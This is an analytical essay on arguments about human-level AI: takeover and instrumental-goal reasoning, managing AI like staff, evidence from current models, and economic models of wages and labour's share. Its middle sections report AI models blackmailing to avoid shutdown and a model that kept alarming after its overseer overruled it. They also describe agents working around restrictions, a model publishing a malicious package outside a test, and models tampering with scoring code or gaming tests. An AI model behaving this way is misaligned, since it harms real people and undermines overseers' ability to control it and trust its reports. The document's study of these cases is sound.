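Pinker also objects that stories about AI takeovers assume an AI would have human ambition. He argues that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, which is different from wanting something. In his view, people want power because they evolved by competing with each other, and an engineered system need not share that history. Dietrich and colleagues draw a similar distinction between human intelligence and human psychology.

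The objection is a good one, but it is in some tension with Pinker's point about misunderstanding. If goals are separate from intelligence, an AI's intelligence can't guarantee that it has the goal of doing what people mean. Pinker could answer that developers will give it that goal, but the dispute is then about whether they will succeed, and no longer about whether the genie story is coherent.

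Jaron Lanier's essay *The Myth Of AI* (2014) goes further and treats the idea that AI is a creature with purposes as mythology borrowed from religion. Lanier, a computer scientist, imagines cheap 3D-printed drones that kill people, and asks whether it matters if terrorists or an AI send them out. He thinks the drones are the problem and the AI is a distraction. Even if the damage is the same either way, the remedy differs, because police can arrest terrorists, whereas stopping the AI might require finding every copy of it.

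Defenders of the risk argument reply that it doesn't depend on AI having human ambition. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, and Bostrom later, that some things are useful for almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee. It could resist being switched off without fearing death, because it can't fetch the coffee when it's off.

Premise 1: The AI has a goal that it will still be pursuing later.

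Premise 2: Staying in operation and gaining resources make it more likely to achieve almost any such goal.

Premise 3: The AI acts on this when the benefit exceeds the cost.

Conclusion: The AI resists being switched off and tries to gain resources, whatever its goal.

Premise 2 does not assume that the AI has any human psychological traits. Premise 1 does assume more than human-level ability, at least as Chen and colleagues use the term, since they hold that autonomy does not add to a system's intelligence. A model that answers one question and stops would gain little from running longer.

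The costs in premise 3 also matter. Let q be the chance that someone would otherwise switch the system off before it finished, V the value of finishing by its own standards, and c the expected cost of resisting. Resistance pays if

q × V > c.

Suppose that resisting has a 10% chance of failing and losing everything, so c is 0.1V. For the coffee robot, q might be 1%, so resisting isn't worth it. For a system that has spent years running a company and expects its owners to replace it, q might be 50%, so resisting is worth it. "Almost any goal" therefore overstates the conclusion, which is much stronger for long projects than for errands.

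Assuming that an AI is only human-level also makes resistance riskier for it. A superintelligence might disable its off switch at no risk, but a system only as clever as the security staff would have to consider that it might get caught. Large numbers of cooperating copies would reduce that risk, so someone who extends this argument from superintelligence to human-level AI may also need to assume Karnofsky's large population of copies.

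An AI can also acquire ambition in a way that neither side emphasised. In 2025 Anthropic tested sixteen leading models as email agents in simulated companies. In one scenario a model learned that a manager was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96% of the scenarios tested, according to The Jerusalem Post. Models were most likely to behave this way when they faced replacement or a conflict between their assigned goals. This is evidence of other aims, although researchers had built the situations to provoke such behaviour.

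Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic later traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and eager to preserve itself, and that Anthropic says its newer models no longer do it. If that explanation is right, the models picked up the motive from stories, much as the reader of a thought experiment does, rather than by working out that survival is useful for any goal. Anthropic's researchers have also explored the idea that Claude is something like a character in an AI-generated story. On that view, Pinker is right that intelligence doesn't by itself produce ambition, but a system trained on what people write may acquire ambition anyway.

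### Managing an AI like a member of staff

The optimistic counterpart of the takeover story starts from ordinary offices.

Premise 1: Managers get good work from employees whose interests differ from theirs and whom they can't watch all day.

Premise 2: A human-level AI is no more capable than those employees.

Conclusion: Managers can get good work from a human-level AI by the same methods.

Premise 1 is true largely because employees have traits that are missing from premise 2. Most employees wouldn't forge a customer's signature even if nobody could find out. They want their wages and hope for a promotion or a decent reference. They also have lives outside the office, so few would risk prison to meet a quarterly target. An AI has no salary or career to lose, and whether it has anything like a conscience depends on its training.

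Some human motives lead employees to act against their manager's intentions. At Wells Fargo, pay and the fear of dismissal helped cause the misconduct. An AI system without a career does not have those reasons to cheat, but a training score that rewards results can have a similar effect.

Managers also depend on employees being different from each other. Suppose twenty employees know about a fraud, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If all twenty are copies of one AI system and share a disposition, the chance is still 5%. Better training could raise it to nearly 100%, which no manager could achieve with twenty people, but somebody would have to find out which disposition the copies had.

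A conscientious AI might defy the people in charge of it. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a test scenario in which Anthropic was about to launch a model that appeared to have failed a safety check. Claude raised the alarm, and a simulated version of the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reviewed the evidence and overruled it. Claude kept raising the alarm and helped an employee blow the whistle. Many people would admire an employee who did this, but a firm that relies on its AI to follow orders, and also to refuse bad ones, has to know which orders the AI will refuse, and one artificial scenario isn't enough to show that.

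Operators also have methods that no manager could use on staff. They can run the same situation a thousand times to see how often a system misbehaves, then retrain it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person. The argument is much stronger if it concludes that firms can control a human-level AI with methods designed for software. That conclusion requires evidence that those methods work, and a long history of managing people provides very little.

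### Evidence from current models

Incomplete instructions still cause trouble. The list of forbidden actions didn't rule out the false tip to the Philadelphia police, but a sensible temp with the same list would probably have left a murder inquiry alone. The model may have misunderstood the task or been indifferent to anything the list left out.

The October 2026 Anthropic report that disclosed the tip groups the unintended actions it found into four categories: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data behind a fee or an access token, and getting round the limits of a web tool. Bot Mutiny quotes the company's explanation that most were forms of "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". This is closest to chasing the measure, since the models were pursuing their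 assigned tasks. When the restriction was part of the instructions, it is the reverse of literalism. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, mentions a separate case in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping just before submission.

Anthropic believes that clearer statements of the target and the permitted actions might have prevented some of these failures, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary. The summary adds that better wording can't be the only defence, because users set ambiguous tasks every day. Anthropic's report doesn't show how common the behaviour is, since it gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude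 workarounds*.

A few months earlier, Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four such incidents. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. According to Anthropic's first account, quoted in Defense One (2026), Claude acted on a false belief about what was part of the exercise and worked only on its assigned task. Human-level ability doesn't rule out this kind of misunderstanding, because the instructions were false. A human tester might have made the same mistake, at least at first.

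Claude Mythos 5's behaviour in one exercise looks more like pursuing the measure of success than like an honest mistake. The model planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out of test* reports that it recognised this as "surely not the intended solution". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the date was in 2026, and published the package. Fifteen real systems ran the code within about an hour. The model had understood what the exercise was for, and its false belief removed the obstacle to completing it another way. There is little sign of other aims, since the model was still trying to do the exercise.

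Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as severe. This is only somewhat reassuring, because just 9.2 million showed enough sign of internet access for Anthropic to examine them more closely, and most of the rest probably offered no opportunity for such an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a separate test by the UK's AISI, with internet access deliberately switched on, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations. All 43 runs were cybersecurity challenges with the model's usual safeguards turned off, so the 21% rate can't be used to predict how it behaves in an office.

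Programming tests give the clearest evidence on flawed measures, because researchers can design them so that a model can pass only by cheating. Anthropic (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on impossible coding tasks. A model that understands such a task should report that it can't be done, and a model that passes the tests has gamed them. In 2025 METR caught OpenAI's o3 tampering with the code that scored its work, then asked it whether the user had intended this. It said no in all ten tries. Misunderstanding can't explain that answer, or why Fable 5 searched for flattering results in Epoch AI's research test.

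Anthropic's case studies from 2026 offer some direct evidence about whether AI systems have aims other than following instructions. They describe agents that altered records, hid a change to some code, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person to act for them. Anthropic classes a failure as agentic misalignment when a model pursues a motivation of its own against the user's instructions, for example to protect another model. But not every strange action needs a motive, and Anthropic's researchers have also asked whether failing systems pursue unintended goals or are a "hot mess" whose actions further no goal.

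The three failures can also lead to one another. In November 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where the tricks worked. As they expected, it learned to cheat. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, it also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or told it to. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

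## Labour or capital: human-level AI in economic arguments

Economists who write about human-level AI mostly assume that it does what its owner wants, so they don't have to consider its motives. They still have to decide whether it enters their equations as labour or capital, and stipulating that it is human-level doesn't settle that.

Labour is the work that people do. Its supply grows slowly because a new worker takes about twenty years to raise. Nobody can own a worker, so the wage goes to whoever does the work. Capital consists of things people make, such as ovens, lorries and office buildings, and then use to produce other things. Firms can buy and sell capital and order more of it, and the owner keeps what it earns.

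A human-level AI has features of both labour and capital. It can learn a new recipe, run a kitchen or switch to another trade, as a cook can. But it also depends on factory-made hardware and has an owner, and a restaurant can order a second one next week, as it could order a second oven.

Whether an economist counts human-level AI as labour or capital can reverse a conclusion about wages. Suppose an economy's output is √(K × L), with 100 units of capital K and 100 workers L. Competition sets the wage at what one extra worker would add to output, which in this formula is ½√(K ÷ L). The economist can then add 300 units of AI to either K or L.

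| | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 0.50 | 50% |
| AI added to capital | 200 | 1.00 | 50% |
| AI added to labour | 200 | 0.25 | 12.5% |

Output doubles either way, but the wage doubles in one case and halves in the other.

History looks more like the case in which wages rise. Trammell and Patel (2025) explain in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, and that hands are worth more where hammers are plentiful. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has been a poor substitute for labour, at least in the United States. This evidence comes from capital that needed people to operate it, but an economist who counts human-level AI as capital can still cite it as reassurance.

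### Byrnes's trilemma

In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2025) considers AGI as both labour and capital. He uses "AGI" to mean a bundle of chips, algorithms, electricity and remotely operated robots that can do what ambitious adults do, including founding companies. He sets out three principles, each with a long historical record.

Principle A: When the number of workers grows, people find new and valuable things for them to do, so labour keeps its value.

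Principle B: When demand for a product grows, manufacturers make more of it and learn to make it more cheaply, so its price falls.

Principle C: The world economy does not keep growing by far more than 100% a year.

Principle A implies that the AGI bundle stays expensive, because there is valuable work for every extra unit. Principle B implies that it becomes cheap. If the price is high, manufacturers can make a fortune by building more. If it is low, entrepreneurs, many of them AI systems, can make a fortune by putting more to work. Either way the quantity keeps growing, and Byrnes concludes that anyone who accepts both A and B should expect explosive growth and give up C. He sets aside the possibility of an AI takeover, although he thinks one is likely.

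The argument needs a further premise about how quickly the bundle can reproduce itself. If the chip factories, power stations and robots take two years to build their own equivalent, the stock grows by about 41% a year. If they take three months, it grows sixteenfold each year. Principles A and B could hold in both cases, so they don't establish growth far above 100% without evidence about building times. Still, 41% would be more than ten times the world economy's recent growth rate, so the traditional view would be only partly right even if construction were slow.

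Principle A also rests on evidence about people, who are customers as well as workers. A million immigrants need bread, haircuts and flats, which creates work for others. The earnings of a million AI workers go to their owners, who may spend the money on rockets or more chips. Demand need not collapse, but the workers' own needs would no longer sustain it.

Several readers objected that "high" and "low" are meaningless without saying what the price is relative to. One argued that wages could plummet while the prices of manufactured goods fell even further, leaving people on Earth in what would now count as luxury. Another pointed out that principle A concerns a chip's price as a fraction of what the chip can earn, while principle B concerns its price as a fraction of the whole economy. The two principles conflict only if one ambitious adult's output remains a roughly constant share of the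 economy.

Byrnes largely agreed with the reader who expected luxury, but pointed out that this requires that some people still own capital, that nobody takes it by force, and that governments can enforce laws that protect human interests. Under those conditions, people without capital could probably live on charity, a basic income or jobs with rich employers who want human staff. He denied that such jobs alone could support people. If humans can only sell to other humans, their combined wealth shrinks as they buy what AI makes. They would need another source of income, and he remarked that if they had one, it would hardly matter whether anyone could get a job.

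Changing the units doesn't seem to resolve the conflict. If an hour of AI work earns $20 and costs $0.10 to supply, the gap is two-hundredfold whether it is measured in dollars or rice, and somebody will want to exploit it. But relative prices would greatly affect how people live. Suppose wages fall by 90%, the price of manufactured goods falls by 99% and rents stay the same. A worker can then buy ten times as many manufactured goods but only a tenth as much housing. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, considers a similar outcome, in which computers, robots and human labour lose value relative to housing, energy and food.

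### Comparative advantage when firms can copy the worker

The best-known argument that people will keep well-paid jobs comes from trade theory. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may become better than people at every task but argues that wages could still stay high. A person or machine has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than others would. Even people who are worse at every task have a comparative advantage in something.

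Suppose an hour of AI work produces 100 reports or 10 meals, and an hour of human work produces 1 report or 1 meal. The AI is better at both, but in the time it takes to cook a meal it could write 10 reports, while a person could write only 1. If the number of AI-hours is fixed, a person who cooks for an hour frees a tenth of an AI-hour, which produces 10 reports. If reports sell for $2 each, her hour is worth up to $20.

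Now suppose that anyone can buy another hour of AI work for ten cents. The restaurant can rent a second copy to cook while the first keeps working on reports. Ten meals then cost ten cents to cook, and the person's hour is worth one cent.

She still has a comparative advantage in cooking, since an hour spent on reports would bring her only a tenth of a cent. Her hour still buys the same number of reports as before, because competition has pushed their price down to a tenth of a cent too. But she can no longer buy things that AI-hours don't produce, such as a flat or the ingredients for the meal. Comparative advantage determines which job she should take, but whether that job is "high-paying", as in Smith's title, depends on what an AI-hour costs.

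Let p be the price of an AI-hour. Since an hour of human cooking replaces a tenth of an AI-hour, the wage is

w = p ÷ 10.

The cook's wage is $20 only if p is $200. If p is $0.10, the wage is one cent, and in practice the cook might earn nothing, because even providing an apron would cost the restaurant more than a cent. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit argued in 2026 that the opportunity cost of a copyable worker is only the cost of starting another copy, and that people whose work is worth very little tend to be unemployable rather than badly paid.

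Korinek replies to Smith that comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade, but not how large either side's gains will be. Horses have always had a comparative advantage over people in something, yet the combustion engine ruined their economic value. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level. Steve Newman objects in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that the theory's simplifying assumptions do not hold with strong AI. Copying seems to be the clearest case, because trade theory usually takes the number of workers in each country as given, and a country of AI workers could add more by copying them.

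Smith answers that computing power is scarce. In his example, a unit of computing power can do $1,000 worth of a doctor's work or $2,000 worth of an electrical engineer's work in an hour, while a human doctor does $200 worth. The computing power therefore goes to engineering, and the human sees the patient. Smith argues that cheaper chips wouldn't change this, because more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more from AI, which keeps raising the value of AI's best use.

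The doctor example works only while nobody can buy a second unit cheaply. If another unit costs $50, somebody buys it and has both the engineer and the doctor. Demand may well keep rising, as Smith says, but a price far above the cost of production also gives manufacturers a reason to expand. His claim that AI's opportunity cost rises without limit therefore assumes that demand stays ahead of supply indefinitely. That is one possible outcome of Byrnes's race, and it needs its own evidence.

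In a 2026 repost, Smith says explicitly that people keep good jobs if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. The soaring cost of chip factories is a good candidate, since people don't need chips to live. Energy is a bad candidate because, although an electricity shortage would make AI-hours more expensive, AI's owners might bid up the price of fuel and food until other people couldn't afford them. Smith compares this with horses, which lost out when motor vehicles made better use of the scarce land and labour that horses needed. He now uses his argument to support laws that stop data centres from taking too much land and energy.

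Whether the wage is $20 or one cent therefore depends on how long the price of an AI-hour stays far above the cost of supplying another, and on whether people also need whatever keeps the price high. The evidence so far supports Smith on scarcity and his critics on how long the price gap will last. Chips are still scarce, but if the thirteenfold yearly fall in prices that Epoch AI measured carried over to whole jobs, the price of an AI-hour would fall from $200 to $0.10 in about three years.

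A monopoly could also keep the price up. If one company controlled all the AI-hours and charged $200 for each, the cook would keep her $20, but only as long as the company kept its price high.

### What four economic models assume

Formal models at least make some of these choices explicit. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) covers the next ten years. Korinek describes an economy in which AI and robots can do any work. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), a chapter for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Restrepo works out where wages end up in such an economy. Trammell and Patel ask who would own it.

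| Work | What it states about AI | What its conclusion also needs | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | It affects about 4.6% of tasks within ten years | AI stays close to the tools of the early 2020s | Change little |
| Korinek | AI and robots can replace people one for one in all work | Machines multiply faster than the equipment and land they work with | Fall as machines accumulate |
| Restrepo | Computing power can do all valuable work and grows without limit | People and AI don't compete for other scarce resources | Settle at a fixed level |
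| Trammell and Patel | Machines can make everything people value, or a close substitute, and are abundant | People go on owning the machines | May be very high, but a shrinking share of income |

Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity by 0.66% over ten years. He multiplies the share of the economy made up of tasks that AI affects, about 4.6%, by the cost saving on those tasks, about 14.4%. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite this estimate against AI's abilities. The multiplication is right, but the inputs come from studies of early language models. If AI could do every task with the same saving, the result would be 14.4%, and a human-level AI at a tenth of human cost would save far more than that. Acemoglu's result is a forecast about particular tools over a decade. Someone who quotes it to show that human-level AI would hardly affect wages has replaced the stipulated AI with those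 tools.

Korinek's model adds machines M directly to human labour, so that output is A × F(K, L + M), where A is the level of technology. The √(K × L) example added AI to labour in the same way, and the wage halved because K stayed at 100. If ovens, buildings and everything else in K had also quadrupled, the wage would have returned to 0.50, and better technology would have raised it further. Korinek's statement that wages fall as machines accumulate therefore holds only if machines grow faster than whatever they work with. That is plausible if land and energy are among those things, since nobody can manufacture more land.

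Korinek also reports simulations he ran with Donghyun Suh, in which AI takes over tasks in order of difficulty. The results depend on whether human work has a most difficult task. If there is always something harder that only people can do, output grows by about 2% a year and wages keep rising. If there is a limit and AI reaches it within twenty years, wages grow at first, then collapse before AI has taken over the last task, and output ends up growing by 18% a year. If AI reaches the limit within five years, the collapse begins in year three. In a fourth scenario, a burst of automation pushes wages down, but some human tasks always remain, and wages recover as capital accumulates.

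If "human-level AI" covers all work, the phrase already settles the premise about the hardest task, even though that premise looks like a technical detail. An author who stipulates an AI that can do everything a person can do has therefore chosen the scenarios with a collapse. The question stays open if the author stipulates only that the AI can do everything a remote worker can do.

**Restrepo.** In this model each kind of work has a fixed cost in computing power, and the total supply of computing power grows without limit. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with energy or food, and accessory if it can, as perhaps with fine dining. Computers eventually do all the bottleneck work. Output then approaches

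Y = A × (Q + H),

where Q is the supply of computing power, H is the computing power needed to replicate everybody's work, and A is now what one unit of computing power produces. (Restrepo's full formula counts people in accessory jobs at a discount.) A worker earns A times the computing power that she saves. This matches the cook's wage, which was the price of an AI-hour times the tenth of an hour she replaced.

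Suppose a unit of computing power produces $30 an hour, and replicating each of 100 workers takes one unit. With 100 units of computing power, output is $6,000 an hour and workers get half of it. With 10,000 units, output is $303,000 and workers get 1%. The wage is $30 in both cases, so people don't become poorer in this model, but growth no longer raises their pay.

The wage doesn't fall to a cent because Restrepo assumes that the supply of computing power grows at a rate set outside the model. Nobody in the model can respond to a $30 return by building as many chips as they like, and each unit stays as productive as the last because computers can expand every bottleneck together. The assumption about supply, which Restrepo states clearly, also keeps growth within ordinary bounds, since output grows only as fast as computing power does, or somewhat faster if AI also does scientific research.

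Restrepo also argues that total wages can't end up lower than before AGI, because workers could otherwise move to a zone without AGI and carry on as they used to. The baseline is an economy with no computing power, unlike today's. And the argument fails, as Restrepo notes, if people and AI need the same finite resource. Wages fell in the √(K × L) example because workers who left for such a zone would have to take their share of the ovens with them, and the owners could now earn twice as much by lending those ovens to machines.

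The path to this final state depends on whether AI's skill or affordable computing power comes first. If AI learns to do a job before there is enough computing power to use it widely, wages adjust gradually. If the computing power is already available, the wage for a task can drop on the day AI learns to do it. Workers in the last trade to be automated would earn a large premium until AI learned to do their work too.

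Trammell and Patel's essay concerns inequality more than pay. They argue that adding machines has so far raised wages and lowered the return on capital, which has kept inherited fortunes in check. In their view, this stops once machines can work without people, and nearly all income then goes to owners. In a note added later, they say that people may still work and that absolute wages may be very high. Readers who take the essay as a prediction of poverty wages overlook the difference between the level of wages and labour's share of income.

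Even the falling share isn't guaranteed. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell considers goods that people value partly because a human provides them, such as a concert. Suppose someone's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L),

where K is now the amount of machine-made goods she consumes and L the amount of human-made ones. The first bit of machine-made goods is worth ten times as much to her as the first bit of human-made ones. But she tires of having ever more of them. If prices reflect what a little more of each is worth to her and L stays at 1, human-made goods take 12% of her spending when K is 2, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. Unlimited machines could therefore raise labour's share almost to 100%.

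This result can hold even if machines are as capable as people. An audience may still prefer a human violinist even if a robot plays just as well, because stipulating that a machine has human-level skill doesn't make it human.

Trammell doubts that it will preserve labour's share in the long run. He expects inventors, increasingly AI systems, to keep designing new goods before people tire of the old ones. Coca-Cola's original drink had more than half of the US soda market in 1940 and has less than a fifth now, though nobody has made an exact replacement. Human services also take up time. Many people who prefer a driverless taxi wouldn't choose a human driver even if the ride were free. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are now under 0.6% of US output. Trammell admits that these are analogies, but they make a large economy of concerts and football matches look less likely than the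 formula does.

### Kulveit's critique

Kulveit's broader complaint is that economists represent the world with a few variables, which they choose out of habits formed in economies run by humans. The mathematics is usually correct, but the problem is in assumptions so basic that nobody lists them.

Kulveit gives the example of consumption. Standard models treat people as the consumers and firms as ultimately serving people. If AI systems owned property and had aims of their own, some spending would serve no human. Models also take people's preferences as given, whereas an AI much cleverer than its users might change what they want, as parents change what a five-year-old wants. They assume secure property rights, which depend on a state able and willing to enforce them. And they assume that somebody can count the competitors in a market, which is hard if one system can split into a thousand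 copies and merge again. He points out that even the division into labour and capital has failed before, since an economist studying a slave economy has to decide whether slaves are labour or capital.

One commenter sympathised but was disappointed to find no clear case where correcting these assumptions overturns a model's conclusions. Forecasts of explosive growth or a falling labour share, for instance, don't seem to depend on whether AI systems consume. Kulveit replied that he had chosen not to dissect individual works, but named Acemoglu's paper and Trammell and Patel's essay as two whose central assumptions were implicit and unlikely to hold.

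The commenter seems right about growth and shares. In Restrepo's formula, labour's share approaches zero whether people or machines spend the rest. Trammell and Patel's conclusion about who inherits the earth, however, depends on people continuing to own capital. A reader commenting on their essay argues that AI systems would know more than human investors during rapid change and would end up with nearly everything. If so, the heirs of today's rich would lose their fortunes along with everyone else, and taxing human fortunes would raise very little. Korinek's proposal to give workers a small share of the rapidly growing output also depends on secure property, because it requires a government that can still collect that share.

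In Trammell's concert example, labour's share stays high only as long as audiences want human performers, and a company selling robot performances would have a strong incentive to change that preference. The critique is therefore much stronger against claims about who ends up with the income, which many readers care about most, than against claims about how fast the total grows.

### What labour's current share can show

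Labour's share of income in the United States was at a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports another measure, employee compensation as a share of gross domestic income, which was 49.6% in the third quarter. The two measures count different things, so the gap between these figures doesn't mean that labour's share fell by three points between the two quarters.

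The labour share began falling long before current AI, so these figures are hard to read as the start of the decline that Restrepo and Trammell predict. Barr, an official at the US Federal Reserve, said in November that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and started falling in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). In *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, Phillips (2026) presents a series for businesses outside farming in which the share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010.

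Economists also disagree about the cause. Brent Neiman recalls that he and his colleagues found that labour's share had fallen most where computing and communications equipment had become cheapest, and concluded that firms were replacing workers with machines. If so, the present fall resembles the one in the models, though with far less capable machines. Karabarbounis (2024), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, also examines rising profit margins, the growing dominance of large firms and globalisation, any of which could lower labour's share without AI.

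Pay can rise even as labour's share of income falls. If output per hour rises from $100 to $120 while labour's share drops from 60% to 53%, hourly pay rises from $60 to $63.60. Rising pay would not rule out the more pessimistic models. In Korinek and Suh's scenario with full automation in twenty years, wages grow in the early years and collapse later, so an economist who saw only the early wage figures could easily mistake it for business as usual.

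## How to check an argument for hidden assumptions

Two economists can add the same human-level AI to the same equation, one as labour and the other as capital, and reach opposite conclusions about wages without making a mistake in the algebra. To judge who is right, it helps to ask which traits the AI must have for each premise to hold, and whether anything supports assuming it has them. The seven steps below are one way to do this.

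One example is the claim that because a human-level AI can check prescriptions, a chain of 300 pharmacies can stay open all night without pharmacists.

### Seven steps

1. Write down the stipulation, including the people compared, the tasks and the cost. Here "human-level" might become "catches wrong doses and dangerous combinations as often as the median licensed pharmacist, for the same hourly price". Arguments often start with a modest stipulation and finish with a stronger one, and the switch is hard to notice unless the first version is on paper.

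2. Restate the argument as numbered premises, adding whatever it needs to be valid. The pharmacy argument needs the premise that checking prescriptions is all a pharmacist does at night, which any pharmacist would dispute. If several premises would fill a gap, choose the most plausible one, because refuting a silly premise proves very little.

3. List the traits that each premise needs. Copying, speed, editing, shared memory, pausing, legal status and motives make a reasonable checklist, though it will miss some traits, such as having hands. The pharmacies need copying, since all 300 would run one system. They may also need legal status, since many countries require a licensed person to supervise.

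4. Look for premises that need opposite traits. The chain might cite a six-month trial as evidence of safety and add that the vendor updates the system every week with new drug warnings. The trial is good evidence only if the system stays the same, while the warnings require it to change. Each premise is plausible alone, so a reader who takes them one by one will miss the conflict. The chain could resolve it by updating a separate list of drugs and leaving the model alone.

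5. Change one trait at a time and see whether the conclusion moves. Suppose every branch used a different system. If the plan now seems safer, the original conclusion depended on how correlated the errors were. Someone who changes three traits at once learns only that at least one of them mattered.

6. Replace the AI with a human population, then a company, then a machine. Each replacement brings different expectations, which helps readers who can picture only one kind of AI. Three hundred night pharmacists would make different mistakes from each other. A company that checked prescriptions for every branch would have a contract and could go bankrupt. A weighing machine would need regular calibration, and its maker might recall it. Any of these could be true of the AI as well.

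7. Look for evidence on the traits that matter. This step comes last because it is the slowest, and the others shorten the list. If the conclusion depends on a trait that neither the stipulation nor any evidence supports, the author has to find the evidence or settle for a narrower conclusion.

Steps 5 and 6 often turn up a trait that step 3 missed, so a reader may have to go round more than once.

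### Dennett, intelligence analysts and RAND

The fifth step follows advice from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who coined the term "intuition pump" in 1980 for a thought experiment that makes people feel something must be true. In Brockman (1996), *Chapter 10 "Intuition Pumps"*, he says of these thought experiments, "They're not arguments, they're stories," and adds that they are fine if people use them correctly.

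Dennett was criticising John Searle's Chinese Room, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* recounts how Dennett and the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter replied in *The Mind's I*. Hofstadter said to treat such a case as a tool with many settings and "turn all the knobs". They found at least five knobs in Searle's story, including the size of the system, its speed and the kind of being inside the room. If readers give the same verdict at nearly every setting, it is robust, but if they give it at only one, that detail may be producing it.

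Searle's phrase "bits of paper" was one such detail. Hofstadter thought it led readers to enormously underestimate the size of the program. He then misquoted it as "a few slips", and Searle protested that this misrepresented his argument. Dennett replied that if such a small change could disable the thought experiment, people should know about it.

The advice needs some adapting for arguments about AI. Dennett distrusts verdicts that shift with details that look irrelevant, but the number of copies of an AI is plainly relevant to what they can do. A conclusion that changes with that number may be sound, and varying the number then identifies what needs evidence. Dennett also holds that a thought experiment is less useful the further it departs from reality. This is sensible for his example of a cow that gives birth to a shark, but less helpful for AI, because some imagined systems become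 real products within a few years.

Intelligence analysts use a routine called the key assumptions check, which resembles steps 2 and 7. A 2009 US government primer tells analysts to write down their judgment, list the stated and unstated premises behind it, and ask why each one must be true and when it might fail. Its example is the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington. Early in the investigation, many people assumed that the sniper was a white man acting alone in a white van, but the killers were two Black men in a blue car.

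James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army and published it in 1993. Planners look for assumptions that the plan depends on and that could plausibly fail. They choose "signposts", events that would show an assumption is starting to fail, and then plan how to keep the assumption true and what to do if it fails anyway. For the pharmacies, a signpost could be a rise in errors in the week after an update. The chain could keep its assumption true with a contract that freezes the version, and prepare for failure by having a pharmacist on call.

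It is uncertain how much these routines improve judgment. A 2016 RAND report found that US intelligence agencies did not systematically evaluate their structured techniques, which include the key assumptions check.

### Finding unstated premises with language models

Restating arguments by hand is slow. For *Why They Disagree* (December 2025), Truong, Puranam and Koçak used language models to restate the arguments in 463 transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast, which has featured long interviews with many AI researchers and executives. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet separately extracted each speaker's conclusions and premises, and GPT-4.1 combined their answers. The models marked each premise as stated or unstated and sorted it into one of five kinds: current fact, forecast, cause, definition or value judgment. The final dataset contained 1,130 conclusions about the risks and effects of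 AI.

About 96% of the arguments contained at least one unstated premise. Speakers stated nearly all of their factual claims, roughly half of their causal claims and definitions, and fewer than a tenth of their value judgments.

Many of these omissions are harmless. The models found 31 premises in the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's argument that superintelligent AI poses catastrophic risks that nobody can adequately control. Seven were unstated, and five of those were value judgments. One was that it would be bad if humanity were destroyed, which is too obvious to need stating.

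Yann LeCun, another computer scientist, made an argument with an unstated premise that matters more. He called scenarios of AI takeover implausible, partly because intelligence does not by itself bring a desire to dominate. The models added the premise that these scenarios assume intelligence does bring that desire. This premise is a weak point in LeCun's argument, because Omohundro and Bostrom's argument requires only that staying in operation and gaining resources are useful for most goals.

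To find where speakers disagreed, the team compared 26 optimistic conclusions about extinction with 43 pessimistic ones, making 1,118 pairs. The models classified 1,072 of these pairs as disagreements and searched each for the earliest conflicting premise. On extinction, speakers mostly differed over whether advanced AI would develop properties its designers could not anticipate. On jobs, they differed over whether earlier technologies are a good guide. Values caused little of the disagreement, which is encouraging because research can settle questions about causes more easily than questions about values.

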